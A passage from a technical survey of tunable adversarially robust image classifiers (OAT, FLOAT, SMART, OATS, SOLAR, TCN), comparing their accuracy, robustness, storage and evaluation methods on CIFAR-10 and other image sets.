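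| Separate for clean and attacked images | Layers in use | Clean accuracy, budget 8/255 | PGD-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | attacked | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
| Statistics, scales and shifts | clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Scales and shifts only | attacked | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
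| Scales and shifts only | clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Statistics only | attacked | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Statistics only | clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% | 0.00% |

Separate scales and shifts reproduce almost the whole effect at both budgets. Separate statistics also prevent the collapse under AutoAttack at 8/255, but they don't produce two distinct modes. Both sets of statistics give about 43% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy differs by less than four points. The lack of distinct modes matters more than the collapse for a tunable model, because the user needs modes that behave differently. The mode with clean statistics is still a fairly good operating point, with 89.22% clean and 42.95% robust accuracy.

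Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's other evidence, a plot in which the stored statistics of the two sets of layers differed widely. Images reach a given layer through earlier layers whose scales and shifts depend on the mode, so even the same images would produce different statistics in the two modes. When they recomputed the statistics with the same scales and shifts for both kinds of image, the gap nearly vanished. At a budget of 16/255, attacked images were about as far from clean ones as images with random noise of the same size were. The noise lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

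OAT's plot has a similar weakness, because its points for different λ come from separately trained networks, which differ in every weight. The plot shows that a network trained without attacked images has different internal statistics, but not that those images cause the difference.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) found in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* that attacked images shift the inputs to batch normalization, so the stored statistics no longer fit. They also found that using statistics from the current batch removes the vulnerability due to batch normalization. Zhang and colleagues also saw harm from mismatched statistics. When they combined the attacked layers' scales and shifts with the clean layers' statistics, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 51.33% to 17.1%. When they recomputed the statistics on clean images with the attacked layers' scales and shifts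 in place, robust accuracy was 51.75%. The statistics have to match the scales and shifts, but it hardly matters whether they come from clean or attacked images.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the network is learning two tasks, classifying for clean accuracy and classifying for robustness, rather than handling two domains. On this view, any small set of separate parameters can help it do both. To test this, they shared all the normalization layers and gave the network two final layers instead. At a budget of 16/255, one final layer gave 91.43% clean accuracy and the other gave 16.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two modes appeared again, though both were weaker than with dual batch normalization.

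OAT does not fit this account neatly. On SVHN, a single set of normalization layers was not enough, even though FiLM already provides different scales and shifts for each λ. The small networks that generate these scales and shifts may be harder to train than free parameters, or the statistics may matter more in OAT than in the simpler networks. Testing a version of OAT with shared statistics and two sets of scales and shifts would help decide between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

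In the first row of the table, a network trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images with ordinary batch normalization seems robust under PGD-10 but has only 7.03% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A gap this wide usually indicates gradient masking, in which the attack fails because the gradients are misleading, not because the network is robust. The dedicated models in OAT's comparison use the same kind of mixed loss at the same budget, and OAT's adversarial layers also process both kinds of image. Wang and colleagues tested neither with AutoAttack, so some of the robust accuracy they report for λ between 0 and 1 may be too high.

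### Networks without batch normalization

Mixed statistics are not the whole problem, because a network without batch normalization can also fail. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a vision transformer on clean and attacked ImageNet images with all parameters shared. This type of network cuts an image into patches, represents each as a vector called a token, and uses layer normalization throughout. Its clean accuracy was 82.37%, but its robust accuracy was 0% at a budget of 4/255.

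Very few separate parameters were enough to restore robustness. A vision transformer also has a classification token, a learned vector that it appends to the tokens of every image. Rebuffi and colleagues trained one such token for clean images and one for attacked images, which added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. With the clean token, clean accuracy was 83.56% and robust accuracy was 0.01%. With the token for attacked images, they were 77.69% and 49.87%. Separate scales and shifts in all the normalization layers gave nearly the same results but required 49 times as many extra parameters. Blending the two tokens gives a smooth transition between the modes.

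Sharing the rest of the network lowered robust accuracy by over six points compared with a transformer trained only on attacked images, which reached 56.19%. Raising the loss weight from 0.5 to 0.6 recovered part of the difference, giving 52.19% robust accuracy and, in the clean mode, 83.76% clean accuracy.

In 2022, other researchers proposed removing batch normalization from standard image classifiers, which keeps clean accuracy high during adversarial training. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, these networks do worse against stronger attacks. Removing the layers also gives the user no setting to adjust. A tunable network without batch normalization still needs some parameters that depend on the setting, and the transformer results suggest that their location in the network matters little.

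## FLOAT: adding scaled noise to the weights

Like OAT, FLOAT has two sets of normalization layers, but it has no FiLM layers. Instead, the network adds random noise to its weights in a robust mode and uses them unchanged in a clean mode. Kundu and colleagues trained it only in these two modes. Users get intermediate settings by scaling down the noise.

### Two modes from one set of weights

Each layer of a FLOAT network computes its weights as

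θ̂ = θ + m · α · η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here θ is the layer's array of learned weights, and η is an array of the same shape, filled with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ as the layer's weights. The mode m is 0 for clean and 1 for robust. The scale α is one number per layer, which starts at 0.25 and changes during training. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.04, the scaled noise initially has a standard deviation of 0.01.

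A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and split it into two equal halves.
2. Classify the first half, unaltered, with the original weights and the clean normalization layers, and compute the loss.
3. Run a PGD-7 attack on the second half, with a budget of 8/255.
4. Classify the attacked images with the noisy weights and the other set of normalization layers, and compute the loss.
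5. Average the two losses, then update the weights θ and the scales α.

The loss weight therefore stays at 0.5 throughout training, and developers don't need to choose a list of training values for it. FLOAT uses either the clean or the attacked version of each image in a batch, whereas OAT uses both.

Earlier researchers had already added noise to network weights during training, with learned noise scales. They found that this made the networks more robust but considerably lowered their clean accuracy. FLOAT's clean mode is meant to avoid that loss.

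Training can shrink α wherever noise does more harm than good. Kundu and colleagues found that α was generally high in the first layers and fell to nearly zero in the later ones, where the two modes therefore differ almost only in their normalization. RLNet gets its two modes from separate normalization layers alone, and Kundu and colleagues do not report results for FLOAT without noise, so it is hard to know how much the noise contributes.

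### Intermediate settings and the switching threshold

To get settings between the two modes, Kundu and colleagues replace m with a number s between 0 and 1 after training. For example, s = 0.2 adds a fifth of the learned noise. They got the idea from a smaller network they had trained with noisy weights on attacked images. When they reduced its noise after training, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

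The normalization layers still have to be one set or the other. FLOAT uses the clean set up to a threshold value of s and the attacked set above it. With a threshold of 0, as in OAT, any noise at all brings in the attacked set. With a threshold of 0.5, the noise rises from nothing to its full strength as s goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts again from nothing and rises a second time between 0.5 and 1. At the four settings that Kundu and colleagues tested, this gives:

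| Setting s | Threshold 0: normalization | Threshold 0: noise | Threshold 0.5: normalization | Threshold 0.5: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | clean | none | clean | none |
| 0.2 | attacked | 20% | clean | 40% |
| 0.7 | attacked | 70% | attacked | 40% |
| 1 | attacked | 100% | attacked | 100% |

The threshold matters most at s = 0.2. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 raised clean accuracy by 4.76 points and lowered robust accuracy by 15.9 points, on average over five image sets. Clean accuracy was still lower than at s = 0 and robust accuracy was still higher, so the setting is still intermediate. Kundu and colleagues recommend a threshold above 0 for users who care mainly about clean images. In their 2022 preprint, the averages were 4.95 and 12.37 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

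A threshold of 0.5 also makes the control behave oddly near the middle of its range. Just below 0.5, the network combines clean normalization with full noise, while just above it, the network combines attacked normalization with almost no noise. Training includes neither combination, and none of the four tested settings is close to 0.5. A user who wants a steady change from accuracy to robustness would first have to measure how the network performs near 0.5.

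### Checking the claimed gains

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet34 trained with FLOAT had 94.83% clean accuracy and 22.52% robust accuracy under PGD-7 in its clean mode. In its robust mode, it had 89.1% clean and 56.71% robust accuracy. Switching from the clean mode to the robust mode lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 34.2 points.

Kundu and colleagues compared FLOAT with OAT and with dedicated models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The abstract reports maximum gains over OAT of about 6 points in clean accuracy and 10 points in robust accuracy, while the body reports 6.5 and 14.5. Both larger figures come from STL-10, the clean gain at a setting of 1 and the robust gain at 0.2. The robust gain is hard to interpret because 0.2 is a share of the noise in FLOAT and a loss weight in OAT, so the same number need not mean the same balance in both.

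Compared with dedicated models, FLOAT's largest gain in clean accuracy was 6.96 points, again on STL-10 at a setting of 1. Its largest gain in robust accuracy was 22.52 points, on CIFAR-10 at a setting of 0. FLOAT's own robust accuracy in this clean mode was 22.52%, so the dedicated model's must have been zero. That model was an ordinary network that had never trained on attacked images, so beating it is weak evidence about adversarial training. The preprint reported this gain as 34.92 points, which is impossible if FLOAT's robust accuracy was only 22.52%.

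A later paper allows a more useful check. Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off*, introduced a smaller relative of FLOAT called SMART and listed the older methods side by side on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy, setting 0 | Robust accuracy, setting 0 | Clean accuracy, setting 1 | Robust accuracy, setting 1 |
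|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated models | 94.81% | 0.84% | 87.43% | 55.72% |
| OAT | 92.82% | 21.72% | 88.15% | 53.67% |
| FLOAT | 95.22% | 21.97% | 89.01% | 56.31% |

Here FLOAT beats OAT by 2.4 points of clean accuracy at a setting of 0 and by 2.6 points of robust accuracy at a setting of 1. These gains are worthwhile, though far below the maximum gains on STL-10. FLOAT also beats the dedicated model at a setting of 1, by 1.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of robust accuracy. The 0.6-point difference is too small to rely on, since FLOAT's own results differ by up to 0.55 points between the two papers.

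The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to OAT. Kundu and colleagues trained it with loss weights of 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1 to match their test settings, instead of using Wang and colleagues' default values, and they report that OAT is sensitive to this choice.

Wang and colleagues' dedicated model at λ = 1 had 2.2 points less robust accuracy than the one in the table, so if FLOAT were compared with their published OAT figures, part of any difference would come from the training setup.

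### Where the savings come from

FLOAT takes less storage than OAT because it adds only one scale per layer and a second set of normalization layers, both negligible in size, while OAT's FiLM networks make up about a third of its parameters. For ResNet34, FLOAT takes 21.28 MB and OAT takes 31.4 MB. The ratios are similar for the SVHN network, which has 10.97 million parameters with FLOAT and 15.43 million with OAT, and for the STL-10 network, which has 2.25 million with FLOAT and 3.22 million with OAT.

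Kundu and colleagues also estimate that a layer runs up to 1.66 times faster in FLOAT than in OAT on conventional chips. They calculated this from assumed memory and multiplication times rather than measuring it, and they assumed that OAT runs its FiLM networks for every image. A user who keeps one setting can discard those networks, which removes most of FLOAT's advantage in speed and storage.

In robust mode, FLOAT needs about 21 million extra additions per pass to put noise on ResNet34's weights, compared with 1.165 billion operations for the network itself. Kundu and colleagues call this negligible because an addition can take far less energy than a multiplication. They are more cautious in the SMART paper. The energy gap narrows by a factor of 4.2 when a chip works with 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and some newer designs replace multiplications with operations that use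 only 1.8 times as much energy as an addition. The operation counts also leave out the work of generating 21 million random numbers.

FLOAT trains up to 1.43 times faster than OAT per pass through the data. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of FiLM layers and intermediate loss weights. But a dedicated model, which has no FiLM layers and only one loss weight, took up to 1.37 times as long as FLOAT. If these maxima come from comparable runs, removing FiLM saves only about 4% of OAT's training time.

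FLOAT also attacks half as many images as training a dedicated model does. If a unit of work is one forward and backward pass for one image, FLOAT takes 7 × 64 units for the attack and 128 for the update on a batch of 128, or 576 in total. Training a dedicated model with a mixed loss takes twice as many, 1,152, with 7 × 128 for the attack and 256 for the update, because it uses every image twice. Training a model only on attacked images takes 1,024.

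Attacking half the batch should therefore save more time than Kundu and colleagues measured. Adding the noise probably uses up part of the saving, and a graphics processor may handle the smaller half-batches less efficiently. FLOAT is fast mainly because of its training schedule, which could also be used with other methods. For example, one could train OAT on half-attacked batches, though Kundu and colleagues do not report trying this. FLOAT still deserves credit for matching the dedicated models on CIFAR-10 while training on half as many attacked images in each pass through the data.

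The saving in training time, whatever its source, is much larger when FLOAT is compared with several dedicated models. Training four of them would take up to 5.5 times as long as training one FLOAT network.

### Attacking a network that changes at random

In robust mode, FLOAT's weights change slightly each time it draws new noise. A PGD attack computes each gradient with one draw, and the network then classifies the finished image with another. The attack may fail because the noise is different, even when some equally small perturbation would fool the network under nearly every draw. Measured robust accuracy would then be too high.

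This could also affect the trade-off curve. With a threshold of 0.5, raising s from 0 to 0.2 only adds noise and leaves the filters and normalization layers unchanged. Robust accuracy rises, either because the noise makes the network harder to fool or because it makes PGD-7 a less accurate attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the usual remedy. At every step, the attacker follows the average gradient over several random draws, which points towards changes that work on most versions of the network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends a control experiment in which the attacker fixes the noise and confirms that the attack succeeds before letting the noise vary again. Kundu and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

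Randomized defences have a poor record under stronger tests. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change and one that searches at random without gradients. The paper tested six randomized CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and found robust accuracies 5.9 to 37.7 points lower than their developers had reported. The developers of another defence, based on random image transformations, claimed it was 24 times as robust as adversarial training. According to *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), they had tested it with an attack that approximated the gradient poorly. FLOAT is easier to test in this respect, because an attacker can compute the exact gradient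 for any draw of noise.

Kundu and colleagues tested FLOAT on CIFAR-10 with the version of AutoAttack for randomized networks, which averages gradients over repeated draws of the noise. FLOAT had higher robust accuracy than the dedicated models throughout, with similar or better clean accuracy. This is the best evidence that its robustness is more than an effect of the noise, but they plot the results without giving the numbers and did not include OAT.

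The comparison may also make FLOAT look better than it is at intermediate settings. Dedicated models with loss weights of 0.2 or 0.7 put clean and attacked images through one set of normalization layers, and the similar network that Zhang and colleagues tested lost most of its robustness under AutoAttack. The dedicated model with a loss weight of 1 avoids this problem, so it is a better reference.

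Kundu and colleagues also went through five warning signs of gradient masking listed in *Obfuscated Gradients*. FGSM was weaker than PGD, as it should be. Robust accuracy was about 13 points higher when the attack images came from a different network than when the attacker had full access to FLOAT. It fell to nearly zero as the attack budget grew, and it levelled off as PGD took more steps. The fifth sign is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. They did not test for this, arguing that it cannot happen because gradient attacks already succeed against FLOAT. That does not follow, because gradient attacks could succeed on some images and miss adversarial examples on others.

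Even when robust accuracy is measured correctly, it only describes an attacker who gets one attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone attacking a randomized network can resubmit the same image until the network misclassifies it. If the network classifies an attacked image correctly 95% of the time, it has only a 36% chance of doing so twenty times in a row. Resubmitting the image doesn't help against a network with fixed noise, because it gives the same answer every time.

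Lucas and colleagues then fixed the noise in three published defences. Two were about as robust as before. The third fell from 88% to 67%, but recovered fully when it alternated between three noise patterns. All three defences add noise to the image, not the weights, so the result may not apply to FLOAT. An easy experiment would be to have FLOAT keep one draw of noise permanently. If robust accuracy didn't fall, users would avoid both the repeated attempts and having to generate new noise.

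### Noise as a control for several kinds of attack

FLOAT trains only against attacks that can change every pixel by a small amount. An attacker could instead change a few pixels by a large amount. Researchers measure the size of these two kinds of change with different norms, and networks trained to resist the first kind often remain vulnerable to the second.

*A Tunable Framework for Joint Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Multi-Norm Robustness* (Zheng, Deng and Jiang, 2025) extends noise-based tuning to this problem. The method, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, adds two adjustable modules, CBNI and CCNI, to a network. One adjusts the convolutional layers, which contain the filters, and the other adjusts the batch normalization layers. Together they let the user shift a trained network's emphasis among accuracy on clean images, robustness to sparse changes and robustness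 to dense changes.

One module makes a linear adjustment and the other isn't directly involved in classifying images, so neither slows the network down or leaves it with redundant parameters. Zheng and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of existing methods. However, a user who gives up clean accuracy for robustness must also decide which kind of attack to resist, so the choice is harder and can no longer be described by a single number.

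## Adjusting network size and robustness together

OAT and FLOAT let the user trade accuracy against robustness, but the network takes about the same time and energy to run at every setting. A phone or a drone may also need a network that shrinks when the battery is low or other programs are using the processor. OATS and its successor SOLAR add network size as a second control. SMART and most versions of FLOATS instead make the network permanently smaller.

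### Slimmable networks

*Slimmable Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes image classifiers that are each trained to run at several widths, where width is the share of each layer's channels in use. At a width of 0.5, every layer computes only the first half of its channels, so the narrow network's filters are part of the full network's. Halving the width cuts the arithmetic to roughly a quarter, because each layer computes half as many channels and each channel has half as many inputs. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, needs 4.1 billion operations per image at full width and 1.1 billion at half width.

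Each training step runs the same batch at every width, adds up the losses and updates the shared filters once. With ordinary batch normalization, training seemed to go well, but the finished network classified only about 0.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

Yu and colleagues blame the stored normalization statistics. A channel is a weighted sum over the channels of the previous layer, so its mean and spread depend on whether it sums 16 inputs or 64. The averages stored for use after training combine all the widths and fit none of them, and the error grows from layer to layer. They therefore gave each width its own normalization layers, which add little to the network's size.

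Xie and Yuille also used the statistics to explain why clean and attacked inputs need separate layers, but later experiments pointed to the scales and shifts instead. The statistics are a more convincing explanation here, because the network failed only when it switched to the stored averages. However, the new layers also have separate scales and shifts, so their success does not prove that the statistics were the whole problem.

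With separate layers, the slimmable networks were about as accurate as individually trained networks of the same widths. Across four architectures, their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 2.4 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The narrowest version of one network gained the most, perhaps because training the wide versions also improves the filters that the narrow one uses.

The widths have to be trained together. Yu and colleagues trained a narrow network, froze it, and then trained only the channels needed to widen it from 0.35 to 0.5. Accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 61.0%, while a separately trained network with a width of 0.5 reached 65.4%.

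### OATS: two settings for one network

Wang and colleagues combined slimmable networks with OAT in the paper that introduced OAT. Their extension, OATS, keeps OAT's conditioning on λ and lets the user choose a width of 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and a value of λ for each image.
2. Select a width, with its channels and normalization layers.
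3. Attack the images with PGD, using the network at this width and at each image's λ.
4. Compute the mixed loss and its gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other widths, then update the parameters with the combined gradients.

Every width needs its own attack, just as every λ does in OAT. Each width also needs its own clean and adversarial normalization layers, so three widths turn each normalization layer of the original network into six. When OATS had separate layers for each width but didn't split them into clean and adversarial ones, it did so badly that Wang and colleagues left its curve off their main chart because it would have been out of range.

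They compared OATS with slimmable networks trained on the mixed loss, each at a fixed λ. Users can change the width of such a network but need a separate network for each λ. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off curves of the two methods were very close at all three widths. At a width of 0.75, OATS at its most robust setting had 0.67 points more clean accuracy and 1.34 points more robust accuracy than the most robust fixed-λ network. Adding a λ control to a slimmable network therefore seems to reduce clean and robust accuracy little, if at all. The comparison does not measure the effect of the width control, because both methods have one.

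Adjustable width saves storage rather than training time. Each training step attacks and trains all three widths in turn, which takes about 1.8 times as much arithmetic as training the full width alone, or about as much as training three separate networks of these widths. The saving in training time comes from the λ control.

Yu and colleagues had also used a width of 0.25, but Wang and colleagues dropped it because its robust accuracy was too low to be meaningful, even though its clean accuracy was reasonable. They attributed the low robust accuracy to the network's small capacity. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can fail completely in small networks.

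Later results for quarter width are better. In *SOLAR*, Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained OATS on CIFAR-10 with eight widths. At λ = 1, the quarter-width network had 37.81% robust accuracy, 9.67 percentage points below the 47.48% at full width.

### SOLAR: an output layer for each width

The output layer of a classifier turns the final channels into one score per class. In OATS, all widths share this layer, and a narrow network uses only the part connected to its own channels. SOLAR, published in September 2025, gives each width a separate output layer.

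Tareen and colleagues argue that a shared output layer must handle final channels with very different statistics. In their plots, the stored means and variances cluster tightly at the narrowest width and spread widely at the largest. This shows that the widths differ, but not that sharing the output layer is harmful, so the case for SOLAR depends on its results.

They tested it against OATS on four image datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Both training and testing used the PGD-7 attack with a budget of 8/255.

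| Image set | Number of widths | Largest gain in clean accuracy | Largest gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 1.26 points | 9.01 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 4.71 points | 7.71 points |
| STL-10 | 4 | 1.67 points | 2.72 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 1.76 points | 1.26 points |

The gains in robust accuracy were much larger with eight widths than with four. Competition between the widths for the output layer could explain this, but the image sets also differed. Tareen and colleagues expect only limited benefits with two or three widths, and the original OATS used three.

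Maximum gains can mislead, but Tareen and colleagues also give detailed results for CIFAR-10. The table shows three of the six values of λ.

| Width | λ | OATS: clean | OATS: robust | SOLAR: clean | SOLAR: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 83.12% | 0.55% | 87.83% | 0.91% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 80.71% | 25.51% | 81.43% | 30.35% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73.90% | 37.81% | 75.23% | 41.50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 87.94% | 0.89% | 91.20% | 2.96% |
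| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.90% | 33.10% | 85.95% | 40.42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.12% | 44.58% | 81.65% | 47.48% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 89.96% | 1.31% | 91.88% | 4.70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 87.65% | 36.23% | 87.46% | 43.94% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 82.66% | 46.85% | 84.20% | 49.04% |
| 1 | 0 | 90.24% | 0.87% | 91.90% | 5.14% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 88.13% | 37.18% | 87.76% | 43.98% |
| 1 | 1 | 83.27% | 47.48% | 84.34% | 49.47% |

Clean accuracy improves most in narrow networks at λ = 0. Robust accuracy improves most at λ = 0.1, by 4.8 points at quarter width and by 6.8 to 7.7 points at the other widths in the table. At the two largest widths, SOLAR's clean accuracy is sometimes lower than that of OATS, by up to 0.37 points.

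Part of the gain at full width therefore comes from trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Interpolating between OATS's results at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2 gives about 38.8% robust accuracy at SOLAR's clean accuracy of 87.76%. At equal clean accuracy, the gain is about 5 points rather than 6.8, which is still substantial. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little because Tareen and colleagues report the best of several training runs.

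The additional output layers are small. In a slimmable ResNet34 with eight widths and ten classes, they add 0.08% to the parameters and no arithmetic at any width. The increase reaches 12.3% with 64 widths in MobileNetV2, a much smaller network. Output layers also grow with the number of classes, and Tareen and colleagues leave tests on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to future work.

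### FLOATS and SMART: removing individual weights

Kundu and colleagues made FLOAT smaller by pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They tested three versions of the pruned method, called FLOATS, on CIFAR-10. FLOATS-i removes individual weights anywhere in the network. With a tenth of the weights left, its robust mode had 88.6% clean and 55.92% robust accuracy, compared with 89.1% and 56.71% for FLOAT. Scattered zeros save storage, but Kundu and colleagues expect no speed-up. FLOATS-c removes whole channels, which makes the network faster, but with about a third of the weights left, its robust mode had 86.87% clean and 53.2% robust accuracy. FLOATS slim combines scattered zeros with slimmable widths of 0.5 and 1, and is the only version whose size can be adjusted. At half width, its robust mode had 88.9% clean and 55.44% robust accuracy. A slimmable FLOAT without pruning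 was up to 3.6 points more accurate than a slimmable OAT and trained up to 1.9 times as fast.

SMART also has a fixed size, but its clean and robust modes use partly different weights. Kundu and colleagues first pruned a ResNet18 during training to see which layers needed their weights. The early layers kept a large share of their weights, while the later layers used fewer than half of theirs. The researchers concluded that the later layers have room for two paths, one for each mode.

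Each mode has a mask for every layer, an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer's weights θ:

clean mode: θ ⊙ M_clean

robust mode: (θ + α · η) ⊙ M_robust

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes that weight from the mode. As in FLOAT, η is random noise and α is a learned scale. In the early layers, both masks are all ones. In the later layers, each mask keeps a random half of the weights and stays fixed during training. Training and intermediate settings work as in FLOAT.

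Kundu and colleagues tested this design on CIFAR-10 with ResNet34, which has four groups of layers. With sparse, non-overlapping masks in all four groups, the robust mode had 43.20% clean accuracy and 9.68% robust accuracy. Making the first two groups dense raised these figures to 84.60% and 51.56%. Sharing a quarter of the weights in each later layer between the two modes raised them further, to 89.04% and 57.84%.

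Kundu and colleagues conclude that early layers need to keep a large share of their weights. But making these layers dense also makes the two modes share weights there, whereas masks that never overlap leave the modes with almost no weights in common. Kundu and colleagues also note that a network can usually keep its accuracy with a fifth of its weights if training chooses which to keep, so halving the weights is unlikely to explain the whole collapse. The lack of sharing, or the random choice of weights, may matter as much.

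The gain from overlapping masks is clearer evidence that sharing helps, because the network improved while using fewer weights in total. Each mode still uses half of the weights in the later layers, but a quarter of the weights in those layers now belong to neither mode. Two independent random halves would overlap by a quarter on average, so this overlap needs no special design.

The full comparison on CIFAR-10 uses PGD-7 at a budget of 8/255. Parameter counts are relative to an ordinary ResNet34.

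| Method | Clean accuracy, λ = 0 | Robust accuracy, λ = 0 | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 | Robust accuracy, λ = 1 | Parameters | Additional operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated models | 94.81% | 0.84% | 87.43% | 55.72% | 1× per model | none |
| OAT | 92.82% | 21.72% | 88.15% | 53.67% | 1.47× | 15 million multiply-adds |
| FLOAT | 95.22% | 21.97% | 89.01% | 56.31% | 1× | 21.28 million additions at λ = 1 |
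| SMART | 95.26% | 19.36% | 89.04% | 57.84% | 0.54× | 11.4 million additions at λ = 1 |

SMART matches FLOAT's clean accuracy in both modes. Its robust accuracy is 1.5 points higher at λ = 1 and 2.6 points lower at λ = 0, where robustness matters less.

The 0.54× figure must refer to the weights that one mode uses. If halving the later layers leaves 54% of the network, those layers hold about 92% of its weights. The two masks together keep three quarters of the weights in those layers, so a device that can switch between the modes must store about 77% of the original weights. That is still well below what FLOAT stores and about half of what OAT stores. The zeros are scattered, as in FLOATS-i, so SMART saves arithmetic only on hardware that can skip them.

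### What the size control costs

Making a network's width adjustable can lower its accuracy even at full width, because the full network's filters also have to work in the narrower networks. In Yu and colleagues' ordinary slimmable networks, the effect on full-width accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 2.4.

The loss may be larger with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at λ = 1, the full-width network in Tareen and colleagues' eight-width OATS scored 4.8 points lower in clean accuracy and 4.4 points lower in robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues' OAT. SOLAR recovers 1.1 points of the clean accuracy and 2.0 points of the robust accuracy. The width control probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Tareen and colleagues trained for 120 passes through the data and Wang and colleagues for 200.

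The network loses more accuracy at smaller widths, and the loss grows quickly below half width. In SOLAR at λ = 1, reducing the width from full to 0.75 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. Reducing it to 0.5 lowers them by 2.7 and 2.0 points, and reducing it to 0.25 lowers them by 9.1 and 8.0. On the easier SVHN images, an eighth-width network reached 94.01% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy at its best settings and took up 387 KB.

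These figures understate how much clean accuracy users lose with a smaller network if they need a certain level of robustness, because the full network could reach the same level at a lower λ. SOLAR has 47.48% robust accuracy at half width with λ = 1 and 47.44% at full width with λ = 0.4. Clean accuracy is 81.65% at half width and 86.20% at full width, so reducing the arithmetic by about three quarters lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points at equal robustness. For users who want only clean accuracy and set λ to 0, the same reduction lowers it by 0.7 points.

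FLOATS slim seems to lose less accuracy than SOLAR from having an adjustable size. At half width, its robust mode scored only 0.2 points lower in clean accuracy and 1.3 points lower in robust accuracy than the full FLOAT network. Fitting only two widths into one network may have helped, but FLOATS slim also differs from SOLAR in its noise, pruning and training.

A device that narrows its network to save power without changing λ becomes easier to attack. With SOLAR at λ = 0.1, robust accuracy falls from 43.98% at full width to 40.42% at half width and 30.35% at quarter width. At half width, raising λ to 0.4 brings robust accuracy back up to 44.57%, with 84.48% clean accuracy. At quarter width, robust accuracy reaches only 41.50% even at λ = 1.

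## TCN: one network conditioned on the attack budget

OAT, FLOAT and their slimmable variants train against attacks of a single strength, normally 8/255, and let the user adjust something else, such as the loss weight or the amount of noise. In Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (TCN), the user adjusts the attack budget ε itself. A budget such as ε = 4/255 is easier to interpret than a loss weight such as λ = 0.4 because it describes the attacker rather than the training recipe.

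### How the budget enters the network

TCN's objective is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training with one more average:

minimize over θ: E over (x, y) of E over ε of [ max L(f(x + δ, ε; θ), y), over all δ of size at most ε ]

The outer average is over the labelled images, and the inner one is over budgets ε drawn from a distribution P. Each training step draws a budget, conditions the network on it, attacks the image within that budget and updates the parameters on the attacked image. At ε = 0 the attacker can't change the image, so the network trains on the clean one. Like λ in OAT, ε appears twice, as the limit on the attacker and as an input to the network. But TCN has no mixed loss, so at every nonzero ε it trains only on attacked images.

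TCN first turns ε into a vector of sines and cosines:

Φ(ε) = [ sin(2πωε), cos(2πωε) ]

ω is a list of random frequencies drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) explain why this helps in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*. A small network given a plain number easily learns gradual changes in its output but has great trouble with rapid ones, and the sines and cosines remove much of this difficulty. They found that σ matters much more than the shape of the distribution. The network underfits if σ is too small and does badly between its training points if σ is too large.

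The similarity of two encoded budgets depends only on the difference Δ between them, and for normally distributed frequencies it averages exp(−2π²σ²Δ²). If ε is a fraction of the brightness range, then with σ = 1 the vectors for 0 and 8/255 have a similarity of 0.98, so all the settings get nearly the same vector. With σ = 100, even 0 and 1/255 have a similarity of only 0.05, which is close to OAT's encoding, where every value is unrelated to every other. A useful σ lies between these. Hou and Liu do not report the σ they used, but they found that this encoding worked better overall than a plain number or a separate learned vector for each budget.

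A small network then computes a scale and a shift for each channel, much as OAT's FiLM layers do:

(1 + Γ(ε)) ⊙ h + B(ε)

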